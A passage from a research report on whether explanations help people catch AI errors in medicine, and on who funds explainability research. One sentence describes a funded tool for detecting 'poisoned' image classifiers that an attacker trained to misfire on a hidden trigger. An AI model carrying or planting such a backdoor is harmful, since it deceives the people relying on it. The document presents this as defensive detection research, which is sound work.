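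Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier work for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract data from the 420 papers included. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.35), so newer models had not removed this shortfall.

In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but those gains include the benefit of the AI's advice. The experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks, and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory. The finding does not contradict Haag's estimate, which measures only what the explanation adds.

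Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers of the 2024 meta-analysis learned the right answer after each case. Only ten papers had a condition with such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without feedback, so the pooled results mostly describe people who had little chance to learn when the AI tends to fail.

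When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on only 24 effects. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. If feedback is the cause, explanations should be more useful to a fraud analyst, who can learn within weeks which payments were fraudulent, than to a judge deciding on bail, who often gets no such feedback.

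## Why explanations often fail to expose errors, and what else might

Suppose a computer reports that a maze leads to the north exit and draws the path. Anyone can follow the line and check in seconds whether it crosses a wall, while finding a path through a large maze may take many minutes. A heat map on a chest X-ray offers no such check. If the colour covers a hazy patch in the lower right lung, the doctor still has to answer her original question of whether the haze is pneumonia.

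### Checking an answer without solving the problem again

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this difference accounts for most of the mixed results on explanations. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer with less effort than working it out afresh. They compare the drawn path to a certificate in computer science. For some problems, finding a solution probably takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, but checking a proposed solution is quick.

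Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but the gain also appeared without an explanation, when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and they classified the explanations after the results were known.

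Explanations in the same format can let users check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. But highlighted praise in a film review does not show that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may condemn the film two sentences later.

A heat map can sometimes reveal a fatal flaw, such as highlighting outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. A wrong output often rests on a believable part of the image, so the heat map looks normal. A correct output can also come with an odd highlight, which may lead the doctor to reject the output. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to read the X-ray from scratch, so she has saved no work.

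The clinical experiments mostly fit this account. Heat maps helped radiologists find lung lesions, which have a definite location they can inspect. The maps gave little help to hospital doctors using a biased model to diagnose respiratory failure, because highlighting over the bones showed that the model was using irrelevant evidence but not what was wrong with the patient. The account fits less well with the result that mistakes in written explanations alerted doctors to wrong advice about X-rays. Doctors seem to treat a bad reason for a finding as a clue that the finding is wrong, and sometimes it is a good clue, although it does not disprove the finding.

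If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than many researchers assume, because a doctor can check a white cell count that an explanation cites whether or not the model used it. But some decisions leave little to verify. No explanation can confirm that a defendant will return to court, because that depends partly on future events.

Their paper also objects to outcome-based measures of reliance, such as the catch rate. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This is a fair reason not to blame a doctor for one missed error, but a weaker objection to comparing two tools over hundreds of cases, provided that researchers also report the wrongful override rate.

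### The effort of checking

An explanation that can be checked helps only the people who check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the problem alone and the risk of just accepting the answer. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI gave the right exit about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

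In small and medium mazes, seeing the path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes (50 squares by 50), which were hard to solve unaided, the path reduced overreliance. The same path written as a list of directions did no better than the answer alone. Fifteen people saw a version in which the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none accepted a wrong answer. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

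This may explain why heat maps help doctors so little. A doctor who has to read the X-ray anyway saves no effort by studying the heat map. The result for payment also suggests that reader studies may overstate how much clinicians over-rely on AI, because mistakes in an experiment don't harm patients.

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed a task in which every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, and found that people used these mistakes to catch wrong answers when the mistakes were easy to find. Whether anyone can make a medical model's mistakes equally visible is a separate and harder question.

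### Explanations as a sign of competence

People sometimes catch fewer errors with an explanation than with the output alone, as lay people did when they judged moles with written reasons. Neither account explains this, because an explanation that people can't use, or don't bother to use, should have no effect. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people seldom assess each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. An AI that gives reasons seems more competent, so people accept more of its outputs, whether right or wrong.

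Afroogh and colleagues cite a supporting study in which people trusted placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones. Other results count against it. Clinicians setting insulin doses benefited less from the AI when researchers shuffled its explanations, so the content must have mattered. In the maze experiments, people accepted no more wrong answers with written directions than with no explanation. Perhaps directions such as "left, left, up" suggest less competence than fluent prose does.

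The accounts are compatible, because an explanation may make users more likely to accept an output just by being there, and may expose an error only if the error is visible in it and the user can find it without much effort. Funders can therefore ask applicants what their explanation looks like when the output is wrong, and how long a doctor takes to notice the error.

### Making people think before they accept

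If people accept outputs without much thought, a designer can make them think first. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

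| | No AI | Explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People rejected 52% of the AI's wrong suggestions, up from 36%, but many of them then chose another wrong ingredient. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, down from 72%). When the AI was wrong, even people who were made to think first were much less accurate than those who had no AI.

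These figures pool the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they do not isolate the effect of answering first. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Hospital staff might therefore try to avoid the safeguard.

Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's analysis mattered less for clinicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. However, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The trial did not separate right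 from wrong AI advice, so it does not show how often clinicians caught wrong advice.

When the clinician answered first, the model received her diagnoses, and they apparently influenced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of cases, the analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when she had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software generate the model's answer without using the clinician's diagnoses, and hide that answer until the clinician has answered.

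### Giving the user something to compare

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian et al., 2024) tested a method meant to help doctors verify an AI's diagnosis. The software shows the diagnosis alongside four X-rays from other patients with the same condition, confirmed by physicians. If the new X-ray looks nothing like them, the doctor has a reason to doubt the AI. In the study, 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, each read 12 X-rays and chose from 14 possible answers. The AI's diagnosis was wrong for a third of the images.

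| What physicians saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples outperformed the other displays, but the advantage appears only when the AI was right and is well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. Physicians made only about 69 judgments of wrong diagnoses with each display, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

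Fok and Weld's variation on the maze suggests why the examples might not help. The maze has three exits, and the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit does not show that the other two are farther away, so Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Likewise, four typical cases of pneumonia show the doctor what pneumonia looks like, but not whether this patient's X-ray looks more like heart failure.

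Showing evidence for and against each option addresses that problem, and it helped people avoid the AI's errors in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on illegal posts. But the reasons people wrote in their reports were no better. When the AI favoured too broad a law, 92% of those shown evidence for both sides still chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those shown a single suggested law, though this difference could be due to chance.

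Radiologists did much worse with GPT-4's list of five diagnoses, perhaps because it ranked them and gave only arguments in favour. The two experiments also used different tasks, so it is unclear whether the list's design or the task explains the difference.

### Showing doubt, or declining to answer

A calibrated model gives probabilities that match actual frequencies, so 87% of the X-rays it scores at 0.87 show pneumonia. A doctor can use these probabilities to decide which X-rays need more of her attention. But calibration cannot help her catch confident mistakes, such as a wrong score of 0.99 that the model based on a hospital tag in the image.

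The measured effects of showing confidence scores are disappointing. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. High confidence scores led health professionals diagnosing breast cancer to over-rely on the AI. But confidence scores are easy to provide, and in the three ambiguous results that Fok and Weld describe, people did well with confidence scores and no explanation.

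A model can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The online retailer in the fraud experiments does something similar by sending the payments its model is least certain about to human analysts, but the experiments did not test whether this helps.

How much abstaining would help the ward doctor depends on how well she reads the difficult cases alone. Suppose the model would be wrong about 100 of 1,000 X-rays and abstains on the 200 where its confidence is lowest, which include 60 of those errors. If the model answered on these 200, a doctor who catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs would miss 24 errors and override 14 correct outputs, making 38 mistakes. Abstaining therefore helps only if she reads more than 81% of these 200 X-rays correctly by herself. The model would still be wrong about 40 of the other 800, and she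 may check those less carefully if she assumes that it answers only when it is right.

### Watching results after deployment

Monitoring comes too late for the patient whose diagnosis is wrong, but it can protect later ones. The hospital compares the model's outputs with patients' eventual diagnoses, and investigates or withdraws the model if the error rate rises. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs

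*n* = (1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 315

patients with confirmed diagnoses. If the rise affects only a group that makes up 2% of patients, the hospital has to follow about 16,000 patients to see 315 from that group.

Doctors' experience is a poor substitute for such records. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

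Participants still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In another experiment, physicians failed to notice that the drug did nothing. These results are a reason to doubt that feedback alone will teach users where a model fails. A table of recoveries by label would have made the fault much easier to see.

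### The case for validation first

Ghassemi and colleagues would put validation first, calling rigorous internal and external validation "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". Internal validation tests the model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Both measure how often the model is wrong, whereas an explanation of one output leaves the doctor to judge, often by intuition alone, whether it looks sensible.

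The experiments largely support their doubts about explanations for individual patients. But validation cannot do everything people hope explanations will do. A model that is 90% accurate in every test still produces 100 wrong outputs in 1,000, and a doctor cannot tell from the test results which ones are wrong. Validation can reduce the number of errors she has to catch, or help her identify the kinds of patient for whom the model is more likely to be wrong.

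*Beyond Explainable AI*, by Afroogh, Ghassemi and many colleagues, calls for a more radical change. They argue that a post-hoc explanation of a large network cannot be both faithful and simple enough for users, because simplifying it leaves out or distorts what the network does. They also argue that explanations often answer the wrong question. A heat map that colours a breast lesion tells a radiologist nothing new if she has already found the lesion and must decide whether to order a biopsy.

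They want qualified experts to test and certify AI systems, so that users can rely on the certificate as patients rely on tested medicines. They would also tailor systems to particular groups of users, put the study of AI on firmer scientific foundations, and keep research on models' internal workings for technical analysis. Their criticism does not apply to inherently interpretable models.

The paradox is less decisive than it sounds. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, includes the reply that the ideal gas law is also a simplification but still explains how gases behave. But physicists know under what conditions the gas law breaks down, while a doctor rarely knows when a heat map does.

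Some of the paper's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Afroogh and colleagues cite the fall in accuracy among clinicians who saw a biased model with heat maps, but accuracy fell at least as much among those who saw the model without heat maps.

### What validation leaves out

Cinà and colleagues, who want models both tested and explained, point to the limits of testing. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can quickly become outdated. A model may also fail in one hospital, or in a small group of patients, without affecting the overall figures. They suggest that doctors who see explanations could notice such failures and report them.

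The monitoring calculation supports the first half of this argument, since a fault affecting 2% of patients can stay hidden in thousands of cases. The second half needs evidence that doctors would notice the fault, but few of them recognised a biased model from its heat maps, and the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments did not learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI.

The case for explanations is stronger when developers use them. Cinà and colleagues note that explanations could help a team discard a clinically implausible model before paying for a trial, or learn which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's arms. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help with debugging, as do Afroogh and colleagues. It is still unclear how well this would work in practice, because heat maps in the planted-flaw experiments were worst at revealing flaws that nobody already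 suspected.

A different reply is that people are owed reasons. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. It responds to the philosopher Alex London, who holds that accuracy matters most and that doctors already make many decisions they cannot fully explain. A patient refused a scarce treatment may accept that the system is right 95% of the time and still want to know why it ranked her below someone else.

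Her claim to reasons does not depend on whether explanations reduce errors, so neither validation nor a catch rate can answer it. But it does require the reasons to be true. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, warn that post-hoc rationales produce "ersatz understanding", a false sense of understanding the model. The duty to give reasons is therefore a better argument for inherently interpretable models than for heat maps.

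### The safeguards compared

Making people think first and showing them evidence on both sides have worked best when the AI's output is wrong, but those results come from lay people judging meals and social media posts. Validation and monitoring can reduce the number of wrong outputs a doctor sees, but they do not help her recognise one.

| Safeguard | Evidence on catching wrong outputs | Main cost | Errors it tends to miss |
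|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation the user can check | Less overreliance in large mazes, none shown in smaller ones | Finding a checkable form for each task | Errors that leave no visible mistake |
| Thinking before accepting | Catch rate 52%, up from 36%, among lay people | Time, unpopularity and more right outputs rejected | Errors the user would also make |
| Confirmed example images | No gain among 69 physicians (27% correct with or without) | A library of confirmed cases | Conditions that look alike |
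| Calibrated confidence | No gain over an explanation alone | Recalibration for new groups of patients | Confident errors |
| Abstaining | Effect not established | More cases for the doctor to judge alone | Confident errors |
| Evidence for and against each option | 74% correct, against 46% with one suggestion, among lay people | Slower decisions | Errors with convincing arguments behind them |
| Monitoring | Does not flag single outputs | Following up patients' diagnoses | Early errors and those in small groups |
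| Validation | Does not flag single outputs | Test patients from several hospitals | Rare failures and later changes |

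## Who funds explainability research now, and what the money buys

Most large public programmes on explainable AI pay researchers to develop new explanation methods. Some also pay for tests with users, as DARPA's first programme did on a large scale. Money for evaluating tools already in use tends to come from health funders, whose interests are much wider than explanations.

For the chest X-ray model, one grant would develop a better heat map, a second would run a reader study to see whether doctors catch more errors with it, and a third would follow patients after a hospital started using the tool. A funder can spend heavily on the first without learning whether doctors catch more errors or how patients fare.

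### DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective by the people who managed and evaluated the programme. DARPA chose 11 teams to develop explanation methods and one to study the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. The schedule allowed 18 months for demonstrations and 30 months for comparing the results. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the developers' job was to make models more explainable and design the displays users would see.

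The retrospective gives no total cost. Charles River Analytics, a research company, led a team with a four-year contract worth close to $8 million (Daigle, 2017, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*). A researcher at Michigan Technological University received $808,450 over four years for work on the psychology of explanation (Michigan Tech, 2017, *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant*). Nothing suggests that the 11 teams received equal amounts, so multiplying the larger contract by 11 would not give a reliable total.

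About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 (85%) did an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. That is a lot of testing for this field, though results from online participants are weak evidence of how professionals would respond.

DARPA had planned to compare the teams on common problems set by the government. The evaluators decided it would be more valuable to explore many approaches in many domains, so the teams worked on different tasks and nobody could rank their methods directly. The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a system for scoring how well each user study was designed, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. The scores did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone.

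*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, reports that users in the studies preferred a system that explained its decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. These findings fit the later maze experiments, in which a drawn path reduced overreliance only when the maze was hard.

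Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what most of the clinical experiments found. The slides give no figures for this and cite an evaluation report from May 2019, after the first phase. "More helpful" could mean a higher rate of catching errors, or a better score on a game or a questionnaire. Without figures, the finding is too vague to outweigh the clinical results.

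*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study in which people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after receiving explanations of it. The explanations improved their understanding of the AI and their joint performance with it, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them. Players could arrange the game to use the AI's strengths and avoid its weaknesses. Ward doctors cannot choose their patients to suit an AI tool in this way, although a hospital can choose which wards use it.

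In another study, closer to the X-ray case, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example images chosen to teach them how a model recognised a collapsed lung. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the model's answer better than they could predict the condition. The examples may therefore have explained the model well without helping radiologists catch its errors.

Some of the money improved models or helped people audit them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was using the right evidence, then corrected its first answer. Its accuracy on bird photographs rose from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains on dogs and aircraft. A team at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears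 in the image. The tool lets people try out a suspected trigger on the model, and those who used it did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020.

Gunning and colleagues call user studies the "gold standard" for assessing explanations and say that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. They found no kind of explanation that suits every user. DARPA also asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, but that proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. The programme produced new methods, an open-source toolkit and better experimental practice. After four years, however, its managers wrote that the field still lacked well-established measures of an explanation's effectiveness, and in their retrospective they do not estimate how many more errors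 users catch when given explanations.

### UKRI's call for high-risk research

UKRI's call, which closed on 20 October 2026, is the first under its flagship AI programme and a pilot for a series that UKRI hopes to run. The £10 million on offer is about 0.6% of the £1.6 billion that UKRI has committed directly to AI, though some of its other grants may also support explainability.

A project can cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80%, or £482,000, and research organisations normally cover the rest. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* for the call expects about 20 grants. Twenty projects at the maximum would cost £12.05 million, of which UKRI would pay £9.64 million, just within its £10 million budget. Because the full cost of the projects is higher than the grant money, a funder comparing programmes should use the same measure for each.

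Projects start on 1 February 2027 and last up to 24 months. UKRI wants speculative research that could produce a "step change" in the explainability of future systems, and it tells applicants they need not achieve all their goals or deliver a new model by the end. It will not fund incremental work, the continuation of existing projects, or applications that are mostly non-technical, such as purely social, legal or ethical studies.

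The call allows tests with users but does not require them. Its scope includes "how those explanations are understood by different audiences", and the application form has a section for health research with human participants. UKRI assesses proposals on their vision and approach, the team, ethics, costs, and the balance of risk and reward, but none of the published criteria covers whether users will catch more of a model's errors.

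A careful reader study of existing heat maps would be a poor fit for this call, even if it were the most useful next step, because its method would be deliberately conventional and assessors might see it as incremental. It is reasonable for a fund meant to produce new ideas not to prioritise reader studies, since a speculative method may not be ready for doctors within two years. But the £10 million will probably produce little evidence about whether explanations work in hospitals unless applicants choose to study that question.

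A team could afford to develop a method and test it, so cost is not the main obstacle. The three-arm trial described earlier needs 219 clinicians to read 100 X-rays each. At two minutes per X-ray, that is 730 hours of work, which would cost £73,000 at £100 an hour. This is about 15% of a full-size UKRI grant, before the cost of recruiting the clinicians, assembling the cases and employing trial staff. Finding 219 willing clinicians in two years might be harder than paying them.

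How UKRI chooses projects may also matter. Other applicants write up to eight reviews of each application, and the resulting ranking guides the funding decision. There is no panel, and applicants cannot reply to the reviews. Because the call attracts people who want to build new methods, many reviewers may have little experience of judging clinical trials. UKRI researchers who study how research is done will evaluate how well this process works.

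### AI Forge and the return of DARPA

DARPA is again funding work on explanations through AI Forge, a programme it developed with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a federal centre for AI standards. The programme pays university teams to work on problems that matter to national security but that companies may neglect because solving them brings no immediate profit. Interpretability is one of its research areas.

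DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that set the first research agenda in June 2026, followed a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It contains five interpretability challenges:

| Challenge in June 2026 | What DARPA wanted |
|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Tests of which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and of how they behave under stress |
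| Failures after long use | Ways to trace a failure to an earlier step without seeing inside the model |
| Automated explanations | Software that writes explanations for different users and keeps checking that they are true |
| AI agents | Records of how a system sets goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory |
| Scientific discovery | Ways to evaluate AI research that goes beyond human expertise |

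The challenge on automated explanations addresses a problem that the experiments with written reasons exposed. DARPA warns that software could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and it wants continuous verification to prevent this. Verification should catch text that misdescribes the model, but it would not necessarily help with an accurate explanation of a wrong decision, which may be just as persuasive.

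DARPA says researchers must use rigorous benchmarks relevant to military missions to measure how well their methods work, but none of the five challenge descriptions specifically requires an experiment with operators. A team could measure how well its method predicts a model's failures without learning whether operators act on its predictions.

DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave universities three weeks in June to describe what they could contribute, and drew nearly 130 responses. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (Marge, 2026), a letter to researchers from the programme's manager, described projects worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives a maximum of $1.5 million for first-round awards, including salaries and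 overheads but not computing costs.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit organisation, administers the awards. A university may submit one five-page proposal per round on a single challenge, and selected teams then present their ideas in person or online. A council of government representatives picks the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results. By late August, the first round had closed, but the website still listed no active projects or published outcomes.

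According to GovSignals, the second round has two interpretability challenges instead of five. Researchers have to predict emerging failures early enough for someone to act, and to establish what caused a failure and how to correct it. The question about scientific discovery has moved to a new research area, AI assurance. GovSignals gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule, and DARPA expects to invite proposals about every six months.

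The new wording is closer to what a funder interested in catching errors would want, and it resembles the hardest aim of DARPA's 2016 call, which was for users to identify and correct a system's mistakes. But the wording doesn't specify who or what should detect the failure, so a software monitor that stops a system automatically could meet the first challenge without explaining anything to a person.

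The awards are also short. An AI Forge team has 12 months to develop and demonstrate a method, whereas DARPA's earlier programme scheduled 30 months for comparing its methods. A team that wanted to test its method on serving officers would have to obtain ethical approval and recruit them within the same 12 months. AI Forge pays several times as much per project per year as UKRI does, so time should constrain its teams more than money does.

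### Other American programmes

DARPA's CLARA programme funds methods that combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning, partly so that a system can support its conclusions with steps a person can follow. The Department of Defense is funding a related project, SOLIR, with $7.5 million over five years. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the project's aim as a mathematical basis for systems that learn from data and also reason with explicit rules. The team plans to try its software on applications such as autonomous systems and emergency response.

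Both are closer to Rudin's inherently interpretable models than to heat maps, because the reasoning is meant to be part of the system. If they succeed, an operator may be able to check individual steps of an argument, much as people could check the path through a maze. This will help only if the steps are short enough to read and the operator can recognise a false premise. SOLIR's planned software tests could show that the system reasons correctly without showing whether either condition is met.

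The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a group of four universities, has $20 million from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its work covers law, public policy and social science as well as computing, so only part of the award concerns explanations. In August 2026, TRAILS gave five new projects a total of just over $515,000, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*).

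One of the five will examine why people respond differently to the same AI success or failure. It will test whether explanations tailored to people's values rebuild public trust better than detailed technical information does. Unlike much of the field, it studies people directly, but it measures their trust rather than whether they catch the AI's errors.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) support research mainly through separate grants for particular diseases and methods. One NIH institute, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, funded Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with heat maps explaining a biased model's output. That grant produced some of the best evidence on whether explanations protect patients, but someone searching for programmes on explainable AI could easily miss it. The FDA also studies AI medical devices in its own laboratories, where explainability is one topic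 among many.

### Health evaluation, Europe and private money

The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome fund the $60 million Evidence for AI in Health initiative, which pays for evaluations of AI tools in health care, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. Such evaluations can show whether patients do better when clinics use a tool. To measure the effect of any explanations the tool gives, some clinics would have to use it without them. Adding that comparison to an already funded evaluation could be much cheaper than starting a new trial.

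The European Union funds explainability research both through dedicated grants and as part of larger projects. The European Research Council gave about €2.5 million to XAI, a project led by the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti that began in 2019 and developed methods for explaining decisions. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, often makes explainability one requirement of a larger project on trustworthy AI or medical software. A hospital project may spend most of its budget on collecting scans and training a model, and only a small part on explainability.

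Private money goes mainly to mechanistic interpretability and AI safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams studying the internal workings of language models, but they do not publish separate budgets for them. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, and interpretability was one of many eligible subjects. Schmidt Sciences, also a philanthropy, wants researchers to identify the mechanisms behind systems that score well on their training metrics but stop doing what their designers intended when conditions change.

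Some company support is much smaller. Mace AI (2026) is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. The student's laboratory studies interpretability and explainability, and develops ways to evaluate AI agents.

This research is mostly meant for developers who build or audit models, so the poor results of heat maps at the bedside are not a reason to stop funding it. Its successes also don't show that doctors will catch more errors.

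### What the sums include

In the table, "yes" means the work is a stated purpose or a substantial part of the programme, "allowed" means applicants may include it, and a dash means it is not a stated purpose.

| Programme | Dates | Public figure and form of funding | New methods | Tests with users | Evaluation of deployed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, explainable AI | 2017–2021 | No total in the retrospective; one contract of nearly $8 million and one grant of $808,450 | Yes | Yes | – |
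| European Research Council, XAI | From 2019 | About €2.5 million, one research grant | Yes | Some | – |
| UKRI, explainable AI | From February 2027 | Up to £10 million, about 20 grants | Yes | Allowed | – |
| AI Forge, interpretability | From 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Yes | Allowed | – |
| DARPA, CLARA | Current | Research awards | Yes | – | – |
| Department of Defense, SOLIR | Five years, announced in 2026 | $7.5 million, one award to several universities | Yes | – | – |
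| NSF and NIST, TRAILS | Current | $20 million for the whole institute | Some | Some, including on trust | Some |
| Evidence for AI in Health | Current | $60 million for the whole initiative | – | – | Yes |

A total of the third column would be meaningless because the column mixes whole programmes with single awards, and maximum budgets with money already spent. The $20 million for TRAILS and the $60 million for health evaluation also cover a great deal of work unrelated to explanations.

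Larger headline figures are even less useful because they cover much more than explainability. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports more than $2 billion of investment in AI since 2018, on a list of work that includes symbolic reasoning and statistical machine learning as well as explanation. Budget documents have the same problem. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) shows that Congress added $25 million for "foundational and applied" AI, a heading that could cover almost all of the agency's work in the field.

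Nobody can therefore calculate from these figures how much money goes to methods and how much to user tests. Even a complete list of grants would not separate the two, because a project that develops a heat map and then shows it to 20 doctors appears as one sum. The figures also omit companies' internal spending, which may well be large, since the companies that build the leading models also employ many of the people who study how those models work internally.

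UKRI publishes the outcomes of its competitions and usually a plain-English summary of each successful application. By 2027, readers should be able to use these records to count how many of the roughly 20 project teams in this call mention tests with users. The summaries may not show whether those users will see any wrong outputs, but UKRI could ask for that information in the reports teams must submit at the end of each year.

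## Ways to rank research proposals

Current spending gives a funder little guidance on whether to pay next for a new explanation method, a reader study or follow-up in hospitals. *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025) lists more than 70 methods used to generate, judge and rank ideas. According to *Ethics and health research priority setting*, anyone who organises a priority-setting exercise must decide how to find the candidates, which criteria to apply and who takes part.

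### Expert workshops

The quickest method is to bring informed people together to agree on a list. DARPA began the AI Forge list this way, drawing 15 research challenges from the views of participants at its January 2026 workshop, the White House's AI Action Plan and conversations with the plan's authors.

The plan had already named interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack as the areas to fund. The workshop could shape the questions within interpretability, but participants didn't have to show that it deserved the money more than an alternative such as better testing. DARPA's report gives no votes or scores, so readers cannot tell which challenges had strong support and which were almost left out.

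Workshops also depend heavily on who is invited. Companies know what they are already working on, which helps a funder avoid duplication, but they have an interest in getting others to pay for research they want. NSF, like DARPA, describes the participants as company representatives, chief AI officers and government stakeholders. If no operators attended, no participant knew first-hand how much time an operator has to read an explanation.

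DARPA updates its list of challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas for the second round, down from 15 challenges in three areas in the first. Frequent updates suit a fast-moving field, but projects last 12 months, so the list may change twice before a project ends. A rejected team can resubmit a revised idea only if it fits the new challenges (GovSignals).

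### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation published in 1963, replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires. Participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own answers. This makes it harder for a senior or talkative person to dominate.

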